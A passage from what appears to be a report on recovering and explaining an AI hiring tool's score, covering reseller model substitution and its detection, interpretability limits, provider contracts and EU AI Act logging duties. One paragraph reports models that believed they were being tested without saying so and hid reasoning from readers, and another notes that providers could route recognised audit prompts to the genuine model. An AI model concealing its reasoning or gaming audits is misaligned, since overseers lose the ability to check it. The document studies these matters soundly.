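The discussion so far assumes that the model name in the response is correct. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a provider advertises one model and answers with another, deliberately or by accident. The substitute might be a smaller version, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. A cheaper model saves the provider money, and a customer who sees only text may not notice the change.

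In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", run by unofficial resellers, that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these APIs with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends chosen prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) failed the test. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

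To measure how often such tests go wrong, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap falsely reported a substitution in 3 percent of tests and missed one in 5 percent. A second method, Model Equality Testing, which compares the outputs of two endpoints statistically, had a false-alarm rate of 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

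Fingerprints need careful interpretation even when the test works. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, a more expensive model, so saving money is an unlikely reason for the mismatch. A test of identity alone can also miss a large drop in accuracy. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 percent for Google's official API.

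We can't infer much about OpenAI, Anthropic or the large cloud companies from these results, because the resellers work outside official channels. The results would matter if the vendor had bought cheap access through a reseller. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper, and nobody can ask a closed reseller for its logs.

Model substitution is harder to detect if the provider does it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each response by how surprising its text would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers may use unusual temperatures or add their own system prompts, but these choices tend to shift all the responses together. The method therefore adjusts for any shift shared by the whole set, then counts the responses that still look out of place.

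An audit took 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes of GPU time. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of requests, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which a provider could plausibly serve by mistake. In one of the settings with longer answers, it almost never caught that substitution.

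None of this can establish which model scored a particular candidate. Mei and colleagues describe partial substitution as "invisible in any single response". Their test also needs the weights of the claimed model, so it can't be used for GPT or Claude. An earlier test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise covers only open-weight models. That paper warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

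Timing is also a problem, because a test on day 45 examines the endpoint only as it is that day. API-TAIL works on ordinary prompts, so a vendor that uses an open-weight model could probably apply it to the responses it saved around day 1. For closed models, cryptographic methods could in principle prove which model ran, but the provider would have to build them in.

### Why a complete log doesn't give the cause

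Now suppose nothing is missing from the records. The vendor has the assembled prompt, the provider has the full reasoning, and they agree on the model snapshot. The candidate asks whether age lowered the score. The log contains the CV and its score, but answering the question also requires the score that the same CV would have received with a later graduation year, which the tool never produced.

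The model's written reasoning fills only part of this gap. If the model wrote that the applicant was "probably close to retirement" and then marked the application down, that would be strong evidence for the applicant. Reasoning that doesn't mention age is only weak evidence for the employer, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic has also published research on internal thoughts in Claude that do not appear in its output.

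Newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that it is harder to catch problems by reading the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these findings is about hiring, but if a model can leave its belief that it is being tested out of its written reasoning, it can presumably leave out a guess about someone's age.

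Interpretability researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, to try to work out what they represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The second model can reconstruct the activation well only if the description contains much of the information in it. Some descriptions included traits the model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

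That is close to what the candidate wants to know, but a model could infer someone's gender without using it in the score. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways, such as varying the prompt.

The provider can do this kind of analysis without a perfect replay. It feeds the recorded tokens back through the model and reads the activations, so the random draws no longer matter. This requires the original weights and the full reasoning, and with a closed model only the provider can have both.

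A convincing explanation can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to show a response to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. If an expert witness claimed to have found the reason for a score by examining the inside of the model, a court could reasonably ask whether the same method also produces explanations for a random network.

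The largest research teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is finding the translation of activations into text tractable, but doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

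Cammarata is less cautious in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though only as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone would still have to use the meanings of individual neurons to explain why one applicant scored 41.

Anthropic made this change partly because of a growing need for forensic work on incidents, and its team has used interpretability to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. A provider can therefore do such analysis when the stakes are high enough, but it seems unlikely to do it for one rejected job application unless someone compels it to.

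### Running the tool again with changed inputs

The vendor can produce the missing comparison by experiment. It scores the candidate's CV many times, changes the graduation year to suggest a younger applicant, and scores the new version as many times. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the year affects the score, at least in the tool as it now runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied prompts for a similar reason, to check their own tool's findings about a model.

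The vendor has to repeat the runs because the same CV can get a different score each time. Suppose that repeated scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the younger version scores 7 points higher on average. If the vendor runs each version once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), about 14 points, so a gap of 7 could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to √(10²/100 + 10²/100), about 1.4 points. A gap of 7 is five times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

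The same runs show how much luck was involved. If the original CV clears the cut-off in 40 runs out of 100, the candidate had a fair chance of passing on day 1 and may have been unlucky. The recruiter saw only one result, and even a perfect log of it can't show how much depended on luck. That may matter to the candidate as much as the effect of age.

The test has limits. Changing only the graduation year may produce an implausible CV, such as one with a first job at age nine, and that might affect the score. Other details, such as the software someone learned first, can also suggest age, so the vendor would need to try several versions. To find out whether the tool disadvantages older applicants in general, the vendor would have to repeat the test with many CVs. Because the result is an average over many runs, it can show that age affects scores but can't prove that it affected this candidate's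 score on day 1.

The test also depends on the vendor's records. Without the system prompt from day 1, the vendor would be testing a different tool from the one that scored the candidate. But the test doesn't need the hidden reasoning or the weights, and averaging accounts for small rounding differences along with the other variation. The test probably gives most vendors the best evidence about causes that they can realistically get.

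The table below applies the three grades to the hiring example on day 45, assuming the vendor used a closed model on the provider's default terms and saved the assembled prompt and the response.

| Grade | Deployer (employer) | Application vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | The score and comment it received; the prompt only if the vendor hands it over | Yes, apart from the full reasoning | Usually not, unless a storage feature or a safety flag preserved the text |
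| Replay | Only by submitting the CV to the tool as it now runs | Approximately, while the snapshot is still available | More closely, if it still has the weights and serving software, but it needs the prompt from the vendor |
| Explain | What the recruiter did; tests with changed CVs if the vendor allows them | Tests with changed CVs; no access to activations | Tests with changed prompts, and interpretability tools that can't yet establish the cause of one score |

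## How contracts divide the records and the blame

The employer can see the vendor's logs, or have the tool score a changed CV, only if the vendor agrees to it or their contract requires it. What the vendor can get from the model provider depends on a second contract. The employer hasn't signed that contract and may never have read it, and the candidate is not a party to either contract.

A vendor that buys directly from a model provider usually accepts the provider's standard terms online. These terms come with a data processing addendum, which covers personal data such as the CV.

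### Who answers for the score

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' online terms. Under these terms, the customer, here the vendor, is responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The vendor must also warn its users to check factual statements in outputs. Under the agreement that OpenAI introduced in May 2025, the customer is "solely responsible" for all use of outputs. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) made developers responsible for how they, and anyone they shared it with, used generated content.

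Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud all offer customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of legal claims that others bring against the customer. These indemnities are for intellectual property claims, so they would cover some copyright claims but not a discrimination claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products. A customer that uses OpenAI's output in a screening tool might therefore lack protection even against a copyright claim.

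The vendor gives an indemnity in return. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the vendor has to cover third-party claims related to its own application, even if it has broken no rule. If the candidate sued OpenAI over the score, the vendor would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic's narrower version covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to breaches of certain rules. But a CV is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the indemnity covers a claim about the CV's score.

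If the vendor tried to recover its own losses from the provider, a liability cap would limit the amount. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and an automated summary by ConductAtlas gives the same period for Google. If the vendor scored 100,000 applications a year and paid the provider two cents for each, it could recover at most $2,000, which would cover only a few hours of a lawyer's time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies the cap to indemnities, so the vendor could owe the provider far more than it could recover.

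### What the vendor can ask the provider for

A vendor with this much at stake would want the provider's records to defend itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms do not require anyone to keep a decision record. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, makes the customer responsible for its retention settings.

The vendor has a stronger right to have the record destroyed than to have it kept. Anthropic's terms treat prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy promptly on request, with exceptions for legal duties and backups. The customer has no matching right to have them kept. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the vendor can ask for a copy of all its data within 30 days of the contract ending, and OpenAI also returns personal data at the end of a contract if the customer wants it. So a vendor that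 needed the CV and the score back on day 20 would have its clearest right to them if it cancelled its account, which is impractical for a company with a product to run.

While the contract lasts, the vendor's best option is probably to rely on the candidate's rights under data protection law. Anthropic promises the vendor "reasonable and timely assistance" in answering a candidate's request for a copy of their data, and OpenAI makes a similar but vaguer promise. Neither company has to find text it has already deleted. The request covers only personal data, so the vendor might still not learn which safety filters ran or whether the serving software had changed.

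The audit rights in both addenda cover how the provider protects data. Customers can normally audit once a year, generally at their own expense. OpenAI can offer a summary of an outside auditor's report instead, where the law allows. Anthropic's customers may use the results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the addendum. The vendor could therefore use an audit to confirm that Anthropic deletes CVs on time, but couldn't use the findings to defend itself against the candidate.

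The promises of help after an incident are similarly narrow. Anthropic must notify the customer of a security breach within 48 hours and cooperate with the customer's investigation, while OpenAI must notify the customer "without undue delay". A breach occurs when a security failure lets someone obtain, change or destroy data. If a tool that is working normally gives an older applicant an unfairly low score, there has been no breach, and neither company promises to help investigate.

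Notice of model changes is also patchy. OpenAI tells customers about updates that materially reduce what the service can do, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave, a deadline ConductAtlas also quotes from the version of the terms dated 1 January 2026. But a change that made scores harsher for older applicants might not count as such a reduction. Anthropic promises in its commercial terms to give 30 days' notice of changes to prices and to the terms themselves, but the terms contain nothing about changes to models. Google Cloud gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. That would help with a replay only if retiring one snapshot counted as discontinuing a service.

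Providers will usually have deleted the log before arbitration can begin. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal negotiation first, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required 60, but the providers usually keep text for only 30 days. Anthropic's terms let either side seek a court order in the meantime, so a vendor that acted quickly could ask a judge to stop the deletion.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
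|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for using outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer, in the 2024 Gemini API terms |
| Duty to keep a decision record | None | None | None in the 2024 Gemini API terms |
| Notice of changes to the service | Nothing on models in the commercial terms | If an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before a service is discontinued |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
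| Cap on provider's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

### Controllers, processors and the abuse-monitoring log

In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles that data for the controller. In the hiring example, the employer is the controller because it decided to collect CVs and score them. The vendor is normally the employer's processor, and the model provider is a "sub-processor", a processor working for the vendor.

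The providers' contracts don't always match this chain. Anthropic's addendum calls the customer the controller, although a vendor that sells to employers often isn't one. But it also incorporates the EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad from one processor to another. OpenAI's addendum explicitly covers customers that are processors themselves.

These roles determine who answers the candidate. Anthropic forwards people's requests about their data to its customer. OpenAI informs the customer and doesn't answer without written permission, except to redirect the person. So a candidate who worked out which model scored the CV and wrote to its provider would end up back at the vendor, which would probably refer them to the employer.

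A provider that logs prompts to catch people breaking its rules is acting partly for its own purposes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use, so a provider may claim to be a processor for the service and a controller for some of its monitoring. As a controller, it can set its own purposes, but it also needs its own legal basis and has to answer people's requests directly.

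Google's 2024 Gemini API terms split the records of a single call between two sets of rules. Google handled a paying customer's prompts and responses as a processor, while usage details, including token counts and whether a safety filter had been triggered, came under its terms for data shared between two controllers. A job candidate could in principle have asked Google for the filter record and the employer for the prompt and response.

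Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations, while still processing them under its processor terms. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last updated on 27 May 2026, goes further. By accepting it, the customer "instructs" Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 60 days and to review them for violations. This lets Google treat the log as part of its work as a processor. How far this counts as an instruction is debatable, because customers must give it to use the features Google designates as "Advanced AI".

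The 60-day limit could matter to the candidate because, if the screening tool used one of these features, Google might still have the text on day 45. But Google stores the text only to ensure safe and compliant use, and deletes it automatically once that work is done. The addendum includes no promise to retrieve it for a customer investigating a complaint.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts are less explicit about abuse monitoring. Anthropic processes personal data only to provide or maintain its services and on the customer's instructions, but it may keep data after the contract ends if necessary "to combat harmful use". OpenAI lists preventing abuse among its permitted uses of customer content. Neither company claims in its contract to be a separate controller for this work. If a regulator decided that the provider was one, the candidate could ask it directly for whatever it had kept.

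### The deployer at the end of the chain

An employer that uses the vendor's tool normally has no contract with the model provider, but may find the provider's name in a list of sub-processors. For instance, the software company BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* adds Anthropic to the list for customers who switch on Claude models, which are supplied through Microsoft Foundry. The addendum limits Anthropic's role to processing prompts and generating outputs, and rules out any "further processing". A customer who read only this clause wouldn't learn that Anthropic can keep text that its safety systems flag.

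A deployer sometimes agrees to the provider's terms without gaining a right to the provider's records. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes a clause from three software agreements in which the vendor's customer agrees to be bound by "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The customer accepts duties that Anthropic can change later. But Anthropic hasn't signed the agreement, so the clause probably doesn't let the customer demand anything from Anthropic.

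Google makes sure it can enforce its own rights further down the chain. Under its May 2026 addendum, some resellers must impose equivalent duties on their customers and give Google rights it can enforce directly against those customers. Under the January terms in Google Cloud (2026), many customers of independent resellers also have a contract with Google. But reselling cloud access is different from selling a hiring tool built on it, so the employer in the example would probably not benefit.

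Even a direct contract is of limited use if the other party has no records. Under its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but not prompts or outputs.

Older terms could also have discouraged vendors from offering this kind of product. In a July 2023 data processing addendum, Anthropic had its customer StackAI, an application vendor, acknowledge that Anthropic's services were not designed for automated decisions about people. Anthropic could also charge for any help it gave under the addendum. Neither clause is among the main provisions of Anthropic's current addendum.

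If an employer's recruiters use ChatGPT Enterprise directly, OpenAI's November service terms say its administrators may be able to see both the content and information about how staff used the service. An employer that buys a finished screening tool has this access only if the vendor builds it in.

### Buyers that get more

The US government can negotiate changes that a small vendor can't. On 30 April 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of the OpenAI agreement without the customer's indemnity or compulsory arbitration. In that version, material changes need both parties' signatures, and OpenAI can't materially reduce the service without an authorized official's consent. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract during a dispute.

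The government obtained much less on records. Agencies remain solely responsible for how they use outputs, and OpenAI still limits its liability to 12 months' fees in most cases and provides audit reports once a year. An added section for OpenAI's government-accredited service requires the agency, not OpenAI, to log the logins of outside users who write prompts and sign in with only a user ID and password. The agreement gives third parties no rights, so a rejected applicant for a federal job couldn't use it to demand anything from OpenAI.

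The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, a voluntary template for public bodies updated in March 2025, deal with records more directly. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging and to help the public body explain an individual result, by identifying the main factors and the input changes that would have produced a different outcome. If the employer were a city council using this template, the vendor would have to run something like the test with a changed graduation year. However, the template leaves liability to the rest of the contract. It also binds only the supplier that signs it, so the vendor would still need terms from its model provider that let it meet these obligations.

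The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 30, their contracts for digital services must oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either for free or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm and its regulators must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier and to copy relevant documents. Supplementary rules from 2025 extend these access rights to cover subcontractors that support such functions.

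Hiring is probably not a critical function for a bank, but assessing loan applications might be. A bank that bought a tool to assess loans could therefore have a way to get the model provider's records that the employer lacks. DORA is mainly about security and outages, though, so an unfair score might not count as an incident. A right of inspection also only covers records that exist, so if the vendor had zero data retention, an inspector arriving at the provider on day 45 would find no text to copy.

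### Whether ordinary customers could get better terms

Deployers and small vendors reasonably complain that they can't bargain. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting an update 30 days ahead, and a vendor that dislikes the new terms can realistically only leave. The EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers, but a company can meet this requirement with a contract that offers little.

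One-sided terms appear to be common. In March 2025, TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre reported that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability and 92 percent claimed broad rights to use customers' data. Only 33 percent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 percent of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the indemnity and promise not to train models on business customers' content by default, and OpenAI also gives the warranty. The figures may therefore be a better guide to the contract between the vendor and the employer. They don't measure how often vendors promise to keep records or hand them over.

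Providers object on grounds of privacy, security and cost. A provider that stored every prompt for a year would hold a large collection of CVs, medical questions and company secrets, which hackers and lawyers would try to obtain. Many customers want less storage, as Anthropic found when it made 30-day retention compulsory for its most capable models. Inspections could also disrupt the service or expose other customers' data. OpenAI therefore requires audits to be "minimally disruptive", and DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A provider can also point out that the vendor already has the prompt and the response and could save them itself.

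These are good arguments against keeping everyone's text for longer, but much weaker ones against preserving the text of a single call when a customer supplies its request ID and says someone has complained. Preserving it wouldn't require an inspection or affect other customers, and the provider could charge for the work.

### Clauses that would have kept the candidate's record

The employer has some choice of vendor, and the vendor can save most of the evidence without the provider's help. The most useful clauses therefore belong in the contract between those two companies:

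- The vendor saves the assembled prompt, the complete response, the request ID, the cut-off and the result shown to the recruiter for 12 months, filed under the application number.
- When the employer reports a complaint, the vendor stops deleting the relevant records and sends a copy within five working days.
- The vendor keeps every version of its system prompt and notes when it changes the prompt, the model or the provider's retention settings.
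- The vendor runs the tool on changed versions of a CV if the employer asks it to investigate a score.
- If the contract ends or the vendor closes, the employer receives its records before anyone deletes them.

With the first clause, the employer could have recovered the score and the comment on day 45 even if the provider had stored nothing. Twelve months is only an example. Data protection law requires the employer to justify how long it keeps CVs, and the deadline for bringing a discrimination claim would be a sensible basis for the period. The British Post Office's contract with its software supplier, Fujitsu, limited how many records it could request without paying extra, and the employer shouldn't accept a similar limit.

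The contract between the vendor and the model provider needs its own clause requiring the provider to preserve the text and metadata of any call that the vendor identifies by request ID. The clause should also cover the full hidden reasoning, even if the provider releases it only to a court or an independent expert, because the vendor cannot otherwise preserve a readable copy. The clause would help only people who complain before the provider's usual deletion date, which the candidate in the hiring example missed by 15 days.

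## What the EU AI Act requires each party to log and keep

The EU AI Act supplies some of those clauses for an employer that can't negotiate them, but only for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for hiring and credit. None of the Act's logging duties applies yet.

### Which tools the duties cover, and from when

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the screening tool, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the delay for stand-alone systems was mainly because technical standards were late.

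The European Commission had wanted the duties' start date to depend on its confirmation that the standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore start whether or not the standards are ready.

The duties won't apply to some tools even then. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's start date for such systems is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the vendor in the hiring example put its tool on the market in 2026, it could keep selling the same design in 2028 without logging anything, and its customers would have no logs to keep.

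A product that calls a model over an API rarely stays the same for that long, because the model provider retires old snapshots and the vendor has to move to a newer one. It is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in the tool's design, but it would be hard to deny if the new model scores the same CVs differently.

These rules therefore don't help the candidate in the hiring example if the rejection happens today. Suppose instead that the vendor launches the tool in January 2028 and the candidate applies that spring.

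### What the tool must be able to record

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording.

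Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Article 12 has no such list for a hiring tool, and it doesn't mention prompts, outputs or model versions.

The vendor might therefore argue that it needs to log only the time, the application number, the score and any error message. It seems to need the model version too, since a substantial modification is hard to spot without knowing which model was running. It is less clear that the vendor must log the assembled prompt. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that a company can log enough for risk detection and monitoring and still be unable to tell which search, tool call or model step determined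 a contested decision.

The same problem affects human oversight. A timestamp on the recruiter's rejection could satisfy part of the logging duty without showing whether the recruiter could have disagreed with the score. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) therefore treats Article 14 as a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding a meaningful record. Article 14 requires that people can understand and override a high-risk system.

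If the tool hands parts of the task to several AI agents, the vendor may also have to assemble the record from several places. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then records the whole decision.

Article 12 is mainly about supervising a product as a whole, rather than answering the candidate's question about one score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the article to Recital 71, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains record-keeping as a way to verify compliance and monitor how systems perform.

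### The unfinished standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Two of them deal with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that ties logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, so neither was finished.

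The international and European logging standards are meant to work together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements and an information model, which is a template for organising log data. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, each system also needs a clear logging strategy. The European standard connects this technical work to the duties in the Act. Vendors don't have to follow it, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

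The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) plans to publish the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* on 30 May 2027, and the European edition of the international standard, *Artificial intelligence*, two weeks later. If CEN keeps to these dates, vendors will have only about six months before the duties start.

The May 2026 draft of the European standard defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from a system's logs how it was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the system's provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft's examples of events include temperature readings, alarm states and processor use, which are more relevant to factory machines than to software that screens CVs.

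Even the version check is difficult when a vendor builds its product on an API, because the vendor has only the model name the provider returns. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the Act points towards, but doesn't yet define, model version attestation, a way to prove which version ran.

The draft's rule on how long to keep logs could help the candidate more. If a system's foreseeable harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until the harm "can be identified and attributed". The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person affected is unaware of it. A discriminatory rejection may well be irreversible, because someone else now has the job. A vendor that followed the draft might therefore have to keep its logs for years, though the wording could change before publication.

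### Logs "under their control"

Article 12 covers what the tool can record. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* places the duty to keep those records on the system's provider, which here is the vendor, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places it on the deployer. Each must keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Banks and other financial firms with their own governance rules keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

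The Act doesn't define "control". On a natural reading, a company controls a log if it can access the contents and decide whether to delete them. The table applies that reading to the places where parts of the candidate's record might be stored.

| Where the log is | Must the vendor keep it (Article 19)? | Must the employer keep it (Article 26(6))? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's database | Yes | No, unless the contract gives the employer control |
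| The employer's systems, after an export from the tool | Not that copy | Yes |
| Customer-held storage in the vendor's cloud account | Probably | No |
| A monitoring company that the vendor hired | Probably | No |
| A conversation stored with the model provider until the vendor deletes it | Probably | No |
| The model provider's abuse-monitoring log | Probably not | No |
| The full hidden reasoning and the provider's filter scores | No | No |

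Nobody has to keep the records in the last two rows. The model provider is neither the provider of the screening system nor its deployer, so Articles 19 and 26 don't apply to it. The vendor can't read the abuse-monitoring log or postpone its deletion. Even if the model is part of the high-risk system, as one could argue, and the model provider's logs are therefore the system's own, the vendor doesn't control them and the model provider could still delete the text after 30 days.

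This gap matters less for prompts and answers, because they pass through the vendor's own software and Article 12 requires the vendor to build a tool that can log. A vendor that recorded nothing would have a weak case if it argued that OpenAI controlled the only log. The gap matters more for the hidden reasoning, the filter scores and the details of how the provider served the model, because the vendor never has those in readable form. They are also among the records an expert would most want when trying to explain a score.

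The control limit also means that an employer has no duty to retain logs if it leaves them all with its vendor. If the vendor went bankrupt in the third month and its database disappeared, the employer would lose every log without having broken a retention rule. The employer could prevent this loss by exporting the logs as they are generated. Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret them.

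Neither retention duty covers records that the system doesn't generate. If the recruiter exported the list and made the decision in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet isn't a log of the screening tool. Neither is the email in which someone at the vendor approved a new system prompt.

A regulator has a similar problem, because Article 21(2) lets an authority demand access to the logs that Article 12 requires only if they are under the control of the system's provider. The 2026 amendment gives a stronger power to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The AI Office supervises most AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and can order that company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could stop it from deleting the records. In the earlier hiring example,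 the vendor and the model provider are unrelated companies, so a national authority would normally supervise the tool and this power wouldn't apply.

### What the model provider has to document

Since August 2025, the Act has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, Article 53 requires these providers to maintain technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, comply with copyright law, and share information with regulators and with companies that build on their models.

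All of this describes the model in general. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), includes a standard form for the documentation. Authorities can request only the items they strictly need, for instance to assess a high-risk system that another company has built on the model. A regulator looking into the screening tool could use the documentation to learn how the provider designed and trained the model, but not what the model returned for the candidate.

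The retention periods differ widely. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. A model provider could therefore keep its risk assessments for ten years, delete the candidate's CV after 30 days, and meet its obligations on both.

The vendor's duties are split in a similar way. Article 18 requires it to keep the tool's technical documentation for ten years, while Article 19 requires only six months for the logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to checking compliance, mixes up the two articles and cites Article 18 for the logs.

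### How an employer can become the provider

A deployer or reseller can unintentionally take on the vendor's duties. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that presents the screening tool to applicants under its own brand may therefore have to meet Articles 12 and 19 as well as Article 26, although it can agree with the vendor to divide the work differently.

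Changing the intended purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers it likely that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field changes its intended purpose and makes the deployer the provider. The employer would then be responsible for the logging capabilities of a chatbot that it can't modify.

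The chatbot's original provider must help in that situation. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This access could help with scoring changed versions of a CV. But the amendment doesn't mention logs of past conversations. The original provider also owes no help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

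### The agreement between the vendor and its supplier

The vendor in the hiring example is the provider from the start, so a different part of Article 25 applies. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The earlier wording, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covered models only under the general word "components", at least in the part about who must sign. The amended version names AI models. It also makes breaches of this paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

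The agreement may not get the vendor the model provider's records, because it only has to cover what the vendor needs to comply. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep only the logs under its control, so the vendor can comply with that article without seeing the model provider's logs, and the model provider can argue that they aren't necessary. The vendor would do better to base its request on its duties to monitor the tool and investigate serious incidents, for which it may need to know whether a filter or a change to the model affected the scores.

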